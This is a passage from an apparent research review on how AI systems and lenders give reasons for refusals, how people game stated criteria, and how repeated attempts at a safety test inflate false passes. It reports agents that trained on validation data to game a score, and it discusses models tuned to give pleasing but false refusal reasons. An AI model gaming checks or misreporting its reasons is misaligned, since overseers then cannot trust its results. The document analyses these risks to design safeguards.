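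None of the models hedged, and only 3% of refusals gave an explanation before the "no". In OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, apologies fell from more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026. Many more refusals (55%) offered help with something else, and 39% went on to provide alternative help.

Putting the refusal first is not necessarily a fault, since the reader learns of it immediately and can still read the reason afterwards. The moral tone is more worrying, because even among refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm, around 40% described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues warn that this could deepen a distressed person's shame, but they studied only the models' text, not how users reacted to it. Their figures also cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how a model words a refusal when it lacks knowledge.

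### What people do next

*Learning from AVA* (2026) gives some idea of what people do after a refusal. It describes interviews with 20 users of AVA, a research assistant that answers policy questions from World Bank reports. AVA declines when the reports offer too little support for an answer or disagree with each other, and it explains what is missing. One user rephrased the question until AVA produced a result, and another took "I don't know" as "half of the answer". A third said that if AVA kept declining, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

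Any of these responses could be right, depending on why AVA declined. AVA declined 40% to 70% of queries when its library held about 50 reports, and less than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000. The small library often lacked the relevant report, so rephrasing the question would not have helped and going to Google made sense. With the larger library, rephrasing might help AVA find a passage its search had missed. Some users took a refusal as a sign of a gap in research, but a gap in one library doesn't mean that nobody has studied the question. The interviews don't establish who chose correctly.

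A few experiments have measured decisions instead of opinions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with help from an AI adviser. The researchers told about half of them that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful. For these people it withheld advice on two of the decisions, with the message "No advice available". Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option:

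| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-described experts were more willing to take advice from an AI that sometimes withheld it. The drop among the others was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggests that the experts' final answers also improved relative to everyone else's. But all the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was unlikely to make their answers worse. A test of appropriate reliance would also need some bad advice, to see whether people rejected it. The stated policy was also untrue, because the researchers withheld advice at random.

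When an AI declines to make a prediction, doctors can miss conditions that need treatment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong predictions. When the AI withheld those predictions and displayed "the model defers to you", accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition the patient had.

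These clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferring AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", and that they should make their own assessment. Some may still have taken a deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong. A specific reason, such as an X-ray too unclear to judge, might prevent this, but the study didn't test one. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may also have contributed.

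The wording of a deferral can also help people decide accurately. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used wildlife conservation data and varied whether people were told that the AI had deferred and whether they were shown its prediction. Telling people about the deferral but hiding the prediction significantly improved their accuracy. Together with the clinical results, this suggests that designers can't assume people will decide as they would have without the AI.

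None of these experiments compared a true reason with a false one. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot refuse to help 22 creative writers and sometimes suggest other activities, such as visiting a café for inspiration. They recorded what the writers thought of the refusals, but not whether anyone acted on the suggestions. The planner studies described earlier also mostly measured preferences, and the one that scored people's plans did not vary whether the explanations were true.

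A direct test would use refusals with known causes. Researchers could give people scheduling problems, some with missing figures and others with conflicting requirements. Each person would get the true reason for the refusal, a false one or none, and the researchers would record what that person did first and whether they solved the problem. Satisfaction ratings would also show how often people are pleased with a reason that misleads them.

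### Tuning reasons to please

These ratings matter because developers use similar ones in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then favours the responses that the second model scores highly. Nahar and colleagues warn that this method can reward guessing.

Their figures show how strong the pressure to guess could be. In the group with rare, explained refusals, wrong answers had an average rating of 2.99, correct ones 3.77 and refusals 1.91. A guess with probability p of being correct would therefore have an expected rating of 2.99 + 0.78p, which is higher than 1.91 even when p is zero. A system trained only on these ratings would never refuse, even when it was certain to be wrong.

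Suppose the developer prevents this by fixing when the system must refuse, and uses ratings only to train which reason it gives. If users like a true reason and a false one equally, their ratings give the system no incentive to pick the true one. If they like one slightly more, training will favour it whether or not it is true.

The reason a physician would prefer to hear from a safe learner could easily be the wrong one. A physician told "we need more data" only has to wait, but one told "your two glucose limits conflict" has to compromise on one of them. If physicians rated the first reason higher, a system tuned to their ratings might give it even when the limits conflict. The physician might then be satisfied with the explanation and leave the conflict unresolved.

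Ignoring ratings altogether would be a mistake, since people who find refusals useless or rude may turn to a less careful system. Zheng and colleagues argue this, and the case of the AVA user who threatened to leave for Google supports it. But a developer can use ratings to improve the wording without using them to choose the reason. The statistical test or solver would determine the reason, and users would then choose between ways of expressing it. Someone would still have to check that the preferred version was complete. GPT-4o's explanations of timetables often left out some of the conflicting regulations, and a shorter, friendlier text could also leave out part of the reason.

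## Credit denials: reasons required by law and how applicants use them

When a US lender refuses someone credit, that person has a right under federal law to know the reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains Regulation B, which specifies what lenders must do. Many applicants change something and apply again, and some of those changes get them approved without making them any more likely to repay.

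The rules cover a lender's decision about one person, so after a safe learner returns No Solution Found, applicants receive reasons based on the bank's old model.

### What a lender must disclose

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under the current rule, CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a refusal must come with either specific reasons or instructions for requesting them within 60 days. When the lender gives its reasons, it must include the principal ones, and it can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant fell short of the passing score.

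The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give reasons that describe the factors they actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if its connection with repayment isn't clear. The interpretation also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant may therefore receive a true reason without being able to act on it.

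Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = savings in thousands of dollars + 2 × number of open accounts

and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with $4,000 and two accounts scores 4 + 4 = 8. To find the principal reason, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The official interpretation accepts an average over people who only just passed or over all applicants, and the two can give different answers:

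| | Points from savings | Points from accounts | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 4 | 4 | |
| Average of those who just passed | 4.6 | 5.8 | Accounts, by 1.8 |
| Average of all applicants | 7 | 5 | Savings, by 3 |

If a score used only two factors, the lender could list both. A real score may use dozens, so the choice of average can determine which ones the applicant hears about. Neither method shows how far the applicant was from approval.

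The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if recent credit inquiries are among them. The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, so an applicant may get two lists. Working on the score factors won't help if the lender refused for a different reason, such as a short time in the job.

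### Missing information or a decision on the merits

If an application lacks information that the lender needs to decide and the applicant could supply, the lender may refuse the application as incomplete or send a notice of incompleteness. The notice must specify the missing information, set a reasonable deadline and warn that the lender will drop the application if the information doesn't arrive by then. If the applicant replies in time, the lender has to make a decision.

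If the lender already has enough information to decide, it can't give incompleteness as the reason for a refusal. Suppose three applicants leave the number of accounts blank:

| Savings | Other information | Can the lender decide? | What the lender should send |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | None | No, because three accounts would be enough and two would not | A request for the number of accounts |
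| $12,000 | None | Yes, because savings alone are enough | An approval |
| $4,000 | A bankruptcy, for which this lender always refuses | Yes | A refusal that cites the bankruptcy |

If the lender told the third applicant that the form was incomplete, the applicant would look for account statements that couldn't change the outcome. The rule prevents this, and so comes close to the standard that applicants should be able to change the outcome by fixing the stated problem.

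The law distinguishes missing information from a decision on the merits, but this doesn't quite match the distinction between insufficient data and a bad risk. The sample checklist in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes "No credit file" and "Limited credit experience" alongside "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". A lender that refuses someone who has never borrowed lacks evidence, much like a dosing program that has only 30 days of glucose records. But the applicant has no missing form to send in, so the lender can treat the refusal as a decision on the merits. Building a credit record takes far longer than finding a bank statement. The checklist does keep these reasons separate, so people with no credit file can tell that the lender doesn't think they failed to repay.

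### Complex models and the rules in 2026

A lender that uses a complex model may not know which factors led to a refusal. In May 2022, the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that such lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. It added in Circular 2023-03 that lenders can't rely on the sample checklist of reasons if the real reason isn't on it. If a lender refused someone because of where they shop, for example, ticking "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would not be enough.

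The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency says it wants to reduce the burden on companies and limit its enforcement to what statutes require. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but in April 2026 the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

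The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not remove it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21, mainly to narrow the grounds for discrimination claims. The amendments left the rules on refusal notices unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court to cancel the amendments.

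The official interpretation still requires the stated reasons to match the factors the lender scored, and it has no exception for complex models. A lender that can't identify those factors therefore has the same legal problem as before. But the CFPB has announced that it won't prioritize action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, so it is now less likely to act against a lender that gives a false reason.

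### Opening an account or saving more

The applicant with 8 points needs 2 more to reach 10, and can get them by opening another account if the stated reason is "number of accounts", or by saving another $2,000 if it is "savings". The two changes may affect repayment differently. Extra savings could cover a payment after a bad month, while a new account leaves the applicant's finances as they were.

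Suppose the lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $500 on one that the borrower doesn't. It then needs a repayment rate of at least 83.3% to avoid a loss. If the applicant has an 80% chance of repaying now, and real savings would raise this to 85%, the results are:

| What the applicant does | Score | Chance of repaying | Lender's average profit if it lends |
|---|---|---|---|
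| Nothing | 8 | 80% | −$20 |
| Opens one account | 10 | 80% | −$20 |
| Saves another $2,000 | 10 | 85% | $10 |
| Borrows $2,000 from a relative until the loan is approved | 10 | 80% | −$20 |

The second and fourth rows are examples of gaming. In the fourth, the reason is connected with repayment, but the applicant can still change the measured quantity without changing their circumstances. The lender could deal with this by counting only savings that have been in the account for six months.

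Gaming a real credit score is harder than gaming this formula. A sample refusal notice from the CFPB lists the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report as a possible reason. Applying for several new accounts can add inquiries, so an applicant who does this to fix one reason for refusal may create another.

### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when people can change their features, at a cost, to get a better result. In a 2016 paper with that title, Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters described it as a game with two moves. The lender first publishes its rule. Each applicant then compares the value of approval with the cost of changing their features from x to x′, and makes the change that leaves them best off:

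net benefit = value of the decision at x′ − c(x, x′)

In this model, whether someone will repay depends on their original features, so every change is gaming. The lender chooses its rule knowing that people will respond to it.

Suppose approval is worth $80 to each applicant and every new account costs $50 in time and fees. It is then worth opening one account to get approved, but not two. With the threshold at 10, everyone who starts with at least 8 can pass. If the lender raises the threshold to 12, only those who start with at least 10 can pass, which is the group it wanted to approve.

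The higher threshold protects the lender at the expense of honest applicants. People who start with 10 or 11 points now have to spend $50 on an account they don't need. If they don't know about this, or consider it dishonest, the lender refuses them although they met its original standard. (Operators who retry a safety test can respond to stated reasons in a similar way.)

### What happens after retraining

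Lenders regularly retrain their models on recent borrowers, so gaming also changes what the next model learns. Imagine 200 applicants with the same savings. Half have two accounts and an 80% repayment rate, and the others have three accounts and a 90% rate. The lender approves only people with three accounts. Some of the first group find out and open a third:

| People who open a third account | Repayment rate with three accounts | Lender's total profit |
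|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | $4,000 |
| 50 | 86.7% | $3,000 |
| 100 | 85% | $2,000 |

In the last row everyone has three accounts, so the number of accounts no longer predicts anything, and a retrained model would ignore it. The lender would have to rely on other information, and anyone who then opened an account on the old advice would have wasted their effort.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse this cycle mathematically. Recourse is advice to a person on what to change in order to get a favourable decision. If someone takes an action a, the model gives the changes as

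change in features = Gₓᵀa

change in true outcome = G_yᵀa

Gₓ and G_y contain the direct and indirect effects of changing each feature. In the simulated data, each unit of education adds 0.5 units of income and each unit of income adds 1.5 units of savings, so each unit of education adds 0.75 units of savings. Opening an unnecessary account would change the features but not the true outcome.

The lender recommends the action that raises the predicted score most, after subtracting its cost. For a score that adds up weighted features, this is

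a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gₓw

where w contains the weights, C the cost of changing each feature, and κ how readily applicants can change. If savings and accounts in the example were equally costly to change and had no knock-on effects, the recommended change in accounts would be twice the change in savings, because accounts have twice the weight.

The formula doesn't include G_y, so the recommendation is the same whether or not the change helps the applicant repay. It doesn't include the applicant's own features either, so someone with five accounts and no savings gets the same advice as someone with the reverse. The lender can use causal knowledge only when choosing the weights, to predict how applicants will respond and how that will affect repayment. In 2023, Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup proposed the more direct approach of recommending changes that improve the applicant's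 true qualification as well as the prediction.

Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged even though applicants keep responding to it. They tried one method that retrains the model completely in each round and another that adjusts it a little at a time. They used simulated loan applicants, each with seven features, and records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, which they condensed to six features.

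On the simulated data, complete retraining settled quickly when applicants could change only a little, but it never settled with κ at 5, 10 or 15, so the advice would have kept changing. On the Taiwan data it settled within a few rounds at every value tested. The gradual method moved steadily towards a stable model on both datasets. An ordinary model that ignored applicants' responses had a higher loss (mainly prediction error) than the stable one, and the gap grew with κ. The theory guarantees stability only for κ below about 0.00000001, so it doesn't explain why retraining settled at the far larger values tested.

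The results support the claim that lenders should plan for applicants' responses. They are much weaker evidence for the paper's other claim, that causal recourse reduces gaming, because the experiments measured loss but not the effort spent on changes that do not affect repayment. The program also calculated every response from the formula, so the results include no responses from real applicants.

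The Taiwan results also depend on estimated causes. The researchers assumed which features affect which others and estimated the strength of each effect by regression. They replaced the clients' actual repayment records with another model's predictions from the same features. A feature that is only correlated with good repayment could therefore count as a cause of it, and a lender needs to tell the two apart to recognise gaming.

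Another problem is that the framework treats higher scores as better, but in the published formulas the simulated approval score falls when income or savings rise, and the Taiwan score is the predicted probability of default. If the code matches the formulas, the simulated applicants improved their scores by becoming worse borrowers. This would affect conclusions about repayment more than conclusions about whether retraining settles.

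### Lenders that withhold recourse

Detailed advice reveals the approval threshold, so a lender may withhold it. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models a bank that can offer each refused applicant a plan for qualifying, such as paying off debt. Some applicants post their plans on an online forum, and some approved applicants post their details. A refused applicant with a plan can follow it or misreport their details to match someone else's. They choose whichever is less burdensome, and do nothing if approval isn't worth either burden. An applicant without a plan can only misreport or give up.

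The bank gains one point for each repaid loan and loses one for each default. It benefits when applicants follow their plans, because they become more likely to repay. But each plan describes an applicant who would only just pass, and such an applicant is usually easier to imitate than one with an excellent record. Chen and colleagues find that in many cases the bank does best by withholding plans from most or even all applicants.

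This can happen with the profit figures from the savings example. Suppose the lender advises 100 refused applicants, and all of them respond. Each one who saves brings in $10 on average, and each one who games the score costs $20. If 60 save and 40 game the score, the lender loses $200 and would have done better by giving no advice. It breaks even only if two-thirds of them save.

Withholding advice harms the people who would have followed it. In Chen and colleagues' model, the average cost of getting approved rises, and more applicants misreport because they have lost the legitimate route to approval. The harm is often greatest for disadvantaged groups.

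They propose a subsidy from a third party, such as a government, to cover part of the cost of real improvement. In the example, a subsidy that persuaded ten of the 40 to save instead would turn the lender's $200 loss into a $100 profit. Fines for misreporting could also help, but the lender would have to check what people report, and a mistaken check can punish someone honest.

The model assumes that the bank can estimate everyone's costs but can't tell a false report from a true one. Lenders that verify income and savings make copying harder, so they have less reason to withhold advice. The bank in the model also has no legal duty to explain its decisions. Under Regulation B, a US lender must disclose that savings were a principal reason for a denial, but it can withhold the $2,000 figure. Withholding the figure makes the cutoff harder to find for all applicants, including honest ones.

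### Explanations designed to mislead

A lender can also manipulate the explanation, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Sameer Singh showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). Many programs search for a counterfactual, here the smallest change that would have brought approval, by starting from the applicant's record and repeatedly making whichever small change improves the prediction most. The program may settle on a large change and miss a smaller one because the path to the smaller one first makes the prediction worse. Starting from a slightly different record can lead it to the smaller change.

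The researchers trained models to exploit this. When the search started from people's real records, two groups seemed to need equally large changes, so an auditor would consider the model fair. When it started from records with a small secret adjustment, it found much smaller changes for one group, up to 20 times smaller in tests on loan and crime data. A dishonest lender could use the adjustment only for applicants it favoured.

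Everyone else would still receive a true statement, since the suggested change would lead to approval. But an applicant told to save $10,000 would be worse off for not knowing that $2,000 was enough. To check for a smaller change, an auditor could start the search from several nearby points or use a solver that proves none exists. For a simple score like the one in the example, anyone who knows the formula can work out the smallest change by hand.

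A lender could steer applicants without a specially trained model by calculating the principal reasons with both of the accepted averages and choosing whichever result suited it. Requiring each lender to pick one method in advance and keep to it would make this harder.

### Secrecy, errors and causes

Secrecy gives lenders less protection than it seems to. Applicants who don't know that accounts count have no reason to open one to improve their chances, but forums and paid advisers can spread the rule anyway. Only applicants with good connections would then learn how to pass, because the lender's letter would not mention the rule.

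Secrecy also makes it harder to correct mistakes. If the applicant with 8 points has three accounts but the lender's records show two, the correct score is 10. A letter that cites the number of accounts gives the applicant a reason to check the lender's count. Colorado will go further than federal law from January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct inaccuracies.

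Basing reasons on the causes of repayment would reduce the conflict, because applicants who acted on them would become better borrowers. But ordinary lending records don't show what those causes are. People with more accounts may repay more often because they have learned to manage credit, or because other lenders had already approved the reliable ones. A lender could investigate by offering a savings plan to a random half of its refused applicants, then lending to both halves and comparing repayment. This would take years, cost money in defaults, and settle the question for only one factor.

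A lender that did know the causes could not leave the other factors out of its letters, because Regulation B requires it to disclose every principal reason. It would have to remove them from the score. In the retraining example, a lender that dropped the number of accounts would lend to all 200 applicants and earn $2,000. Keeping it earns $4,000 if nobody responds and $2,000 if everybody does. The lender therefore loses nothing by dropping a factor that everyone would game, and applicants save the cost of opening accounts. If only a few people would game the factor, dropping it is expensive, and the lender has a better case for disclosing it and accepting some gaming.

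## Repeated attempts at the same safety test

An operator can keep adjusting a candidate until it passes the safety test, just as a loan applicant can open an unnecessary account to pass a credit check. The operator may not intend to cheat, since engineers normally try again after a failure, and doing so is right after a search failure. But if every attempt uses the same safety data, the real chance of certifying something unsafe can be far higher than delta.

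If an operator submits 20 unsafe candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The certificate for an unsafe candidate that passes looks exactly like the certificate for a safe one.

Candidates tested on the same records are not really independent. Twenty slight variations of one model would mostly pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes by luck could be much closer to 5%. But an operator who learns something from each failure can also get a pass much more often than by luck alone.

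### How small pieces of luck add up

Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when people choose their next analysis after seeing earlier results on the same data. Machine-learning competitions are a familiar case. On the website Kaggle, teams submit predictions for test records whose answers the organiser keeps secret, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to exploit these scores when every answer is yes or no:

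1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list matches the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated this with 1,000 questions and raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The accuracy on new questions would still be 50%.

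An honest analyst can get a similar result by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst building a classifier from 10,000 attributes of pure noise. The analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, which played the role of safety data. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the answer in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked strongest in the training data. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

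Checking each attribute on the holdout made the final check on the same holdout worthless, even though it looks like good practice. An engineer could make the same mistake with a fairness requirement by testing hundreds of small adjustments on the safety data, keeping those that seemed to narrow the gap between groups, and combining them.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm, the Ladder, that reveals less. It stores a team's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the team learns only that it has not improved enough.

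The guarantee covers the best score so far, not the score of every submission. After k submissions on n test records, the published score is very likely to be within roughly

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the truth, leaving out a constant factor. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack with random answers can produce an error of around √(k/n). A hundred times as many submissions would make that error ten times larger, but would barely change the Ladder's bound.

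Because of the cube root, making scores ten times as accurate takes about a thousand times as many test records. Zheng's rule of thumb gives about 1,000 records for scores accurate to 0.1 and about a million for scores accurate to 0.01. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the bound by adding random noise to the comparisons and the published scores. By the same rough estimate, the improved bound would require about 100,000 records for an accuracy of 0.01.

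Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten of the final ranking, the only change was that the sixth and eighth entries swapped places. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a normal competition, but it doesn't show that the Ladder protects against overfitting, because the teams had hardly overfitted to the leaderboard. That evidence comes from the simulated attack, where the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth and Kaggle's did not.

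Both experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its step size automatically, which the guarantee does not cover. Zheng found an attack on this version. The attacker submits a list that is half yes and half no, then swaps one yes with one no in each new submission. When two lists differ in only two answers, a tiny improvement is enough to count as significant, so the score can rise gradually.

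### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, lets an analyst ask many questions about a holdout. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two answers agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

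The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of disagreements between training and holdout results grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask an almost unlimited number of questions, but frequent overfitting soon uses up the allowed disagreements.

In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. When 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier. The researchers used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the results support the method but do not test its proven guarantee.

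A safety test can reveal even less, because the operator needs only a pass. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose telling a scientist only whether a hypothesis passed, not how close it came. If the scientist stops after the first success, the correction for repeated testing is then the same as for a list of hypotheses fixed in advance.

### Why benchmarks have held up

Years of reuse have not stopped the best-known tests in machine learning from working. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe how researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled images. Every model did worse on the new images, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) puts the drops at 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, and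 attributes most of them to differences between the old and new images.

Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so there are fewer distinct attempts than it seems. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements on the previous best, so they roughly follow the Ladder without intending to.

These results are less reassuring for a safety test. A ranking doesn't change if luck raises every score by the same amount, but a certificate depends on how one score compares with a fixed limit, so a little luck can turn a failure into a pass. Seldonian searches also tend to pick candidates near the limit, where luck is most likely to change the result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a similar problem in tuning prompts for language models. When developers choose a prompt using a benchmark's own examples, the winning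 prompt's score on those examples partly reflects luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

### The price of a reason

The guarantees for the Ladder and for pass-or-fail answers both come from counting the candidates that feedback could lead to. If the feedback can take only a limited number of forms, the operator can respond with only a limited number of candidates, and correcting for that number keeps the certificate valid. The calculation below applies this method to a learner that gives a reason whenever it declines. It doesn't come from any of these papers, although Dwork and colleagues note that answers with more possible values multiply the count in the same way.

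The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The operator has at most k attempts and stops at the first pass.
- Each failure produces one of r possible messages, and both k and the list of messages are settled before testing begins.
- The operator learns nothing else about the safety data.
- For any candidate chosen without knowledge of the safety data, the test's error probability is no higher than its setting.

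If every message is just "fail", the operator could write the whole plan in advance as a list of k candidates to submit in order until one passes. By the union bound, testing each candidate at delta divided by k keeps the total risk within delta.

With three possible reasons, the plan branches. There is one first candidate, but there may be three different second candidates, one for each reason. Each of those can lead to three more. Over five attempts, the plan contains

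1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

candidates. The general formula is

1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1) = (r^k − 1) / (r − 1)

The operator will submit at most five of the 121 candidates, but the safety data influence which five. Suppose the first message happens to lead the operator to whichever of the three second candidates would pass by luck. The second attempt then has up to three times the usual chance of a false pass. Dividing delta by 121 accounts for every candidate the operator might submit.

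Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of records needed for a given margin is proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by the error probability. With delta at 0.05, the logarithm is ln(5/0.05) ≈ 4.6 for bare failures and ln(121/0.05) ≈ 7.8 for three reasons. Giving a reason therefore takes about 1.7 times as much safety data. If g lies between −1 and 1 and the operator wants a margin of 0.1, the figures are:

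| Feedback | Candidates in the plan | Error probability for each test | Safety records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 1 | 0.05 | 600 |
| "Fail", five attempts | 5 | 0.01 | 920 |
| One of 3 reasons, five attempts | 121 | 0.0004 | 1,560 |
| One of 100 messages, five attempts | 101,010,101 | 0.0000000005 | 4,290 |

The three reasons might be "looks safe but unproven", "looks unsafe but unproven" and "shown to be unsafe". The 100 messages might be the possible values of the upper bound that failed the test, rounded up to two decimal places and capped at 1. Reporting that number takes about 4.7 times as much data as reporting only "fail".

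A long series of attempts also increases the amount of data needed. With 20 attempts and three possible reasons, the plan has about 1.7 billion candidates and needs about four times as much data as it would for 20 failures reported without reasons.

These figures are worst cases. The true risk is usually lower, though the operator can't tell by how much, because most reasons will not point to exactly the candidate that would pass by luck. The calculation also relies on Hoeffding's inequality. The approximation behind Student's t-test may be badly wrong at a setting of one in two billion.

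### Taking the reason from other data

A reason calculated from the candidate data alone does not weaken the guarantee, however detailed it is. The operator could have worked it out before the test, so it adds no branches to the plan.

An explanation based on the candidate data may be less accurate, though. If the learner puts 20% of its records in the candidate data and 80% in the safety data, estimates from the candidate data have margins about twice as wide as estimates from the safety data. They also tend to make the candidate look better than it is. If the learner used the candidate data to predict a pass and the candidate then failed the safety test, the learner may be able to report little more than that its prediction was wrong.

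A third set of records, used only for explanations, would avoid this bias at first. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate set for detailed estimates, as do Nakkiran and Błasiok. With 1,000 records, moving 100 from the safety data to this set would widen the safety test's margin by about 7%. An operator who consulted the third set repeatedly would overfit to it, and the explanations based on it would become less reliable. This would not weaken the certificate, because the safety data would remain unseen.

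### Limiting and recording attempts

Allowing a few retries requires fairly few extra records if the operator sees only "fail". In the example above, the test needs 600 records for one attempt, 920 for five and about 1,200 for twenty. But an operator who finds a real fault after the last permitted attempt has to wait for new data.

If a failed test reveals only that it failed, the learner doesn't need a fixed maximum number of attempts. It can run attempt number j at an error probability of delta divided by j(j + 1). The attempts then use one half of delta, one sixth, one twelfth and so on, and the total never exceeds delta. The learner can keep trying, but the tests become harder to pass. With delta at 0.05, the twentieth attempt would have to pass at about 0.00012.

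A limit on attempts works only if the log includes everyone who uses the safety data. Zheng points out that a competitor who opens a new account for every submission turns the Ladder back into an ordinary leaderboard. Two departments of a bank could get around the limit by accident if they shared their test results. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals could hold researchers' holdout data and return only pass or fail. An outside auditor could hold the data for a safety test in the same way, and would then have a complete record of attempts.

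Withholding the records themselves is even more important when AI agents make the repeated attempts. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told agents based on Claude to maximize their score on a validation set "at all costs" and let them read the examples in it. The agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

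The researchers then gave fresh agents a description of each strategy, at most 128 tokens long, and asked them to rebuild the model without the validation set. The rebuilt models fell clearly short of the original validation score at all 38 of those checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. An auditor could use the same check on a suspicious candidate, but the researchers deliberately made the overfitting extreme, and milder cases may be harder to detect.

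### Using fresh safety data

If every attempt uses new safety data, the learner can fully explain a failure, because what the operator learns from the old records cannot bias a test on the new ones. The old records can also become candidate data for the next search.

A learner must still count its attempts when it uses fresh data for each test. If it tests 20 unsafe candidates on separate data, each with delta at 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Each test therefore still needs a share of delta, but with fresh data, five attempts require dividing delta by 5 instead of by 121 or more.

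In the earlier example, each fresh test would need 920 records, or 4,600 if the operator used all five attempts. Reusing one set of records with three possible reasons takes 1,560 in total. Fresh data therefore require fewer records only if the first attempt passes. A lender with thousands of new loans a month may not mind the difference, but a patient who provides one record a day would need two and a half years for each fresh test.

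### Giving a coarser message

A learner can also reduce the extra data it needs by giving less detail. Naming one of the four basic reasons, such as insufficient data or a search failure, would take about 1.9 times as much data as reporting five failures without explanation, compared with 4.7 times for reporting the rounded bound. The operator would learn what kind of remedy to try, but not how close the candidate came to passing.

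Coarse feedback is often enough to find a better model. In another experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents received one bit after each submission, showing whether the model had improved on their best so far. On all eight datasets, they did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores when tested on unseen data. The researchers suggest that useful changes tend to have large effects, so the exact score adds little. But a bit that means "no improvement" doesn't help someone decide whether to collect data or give up a requirement.

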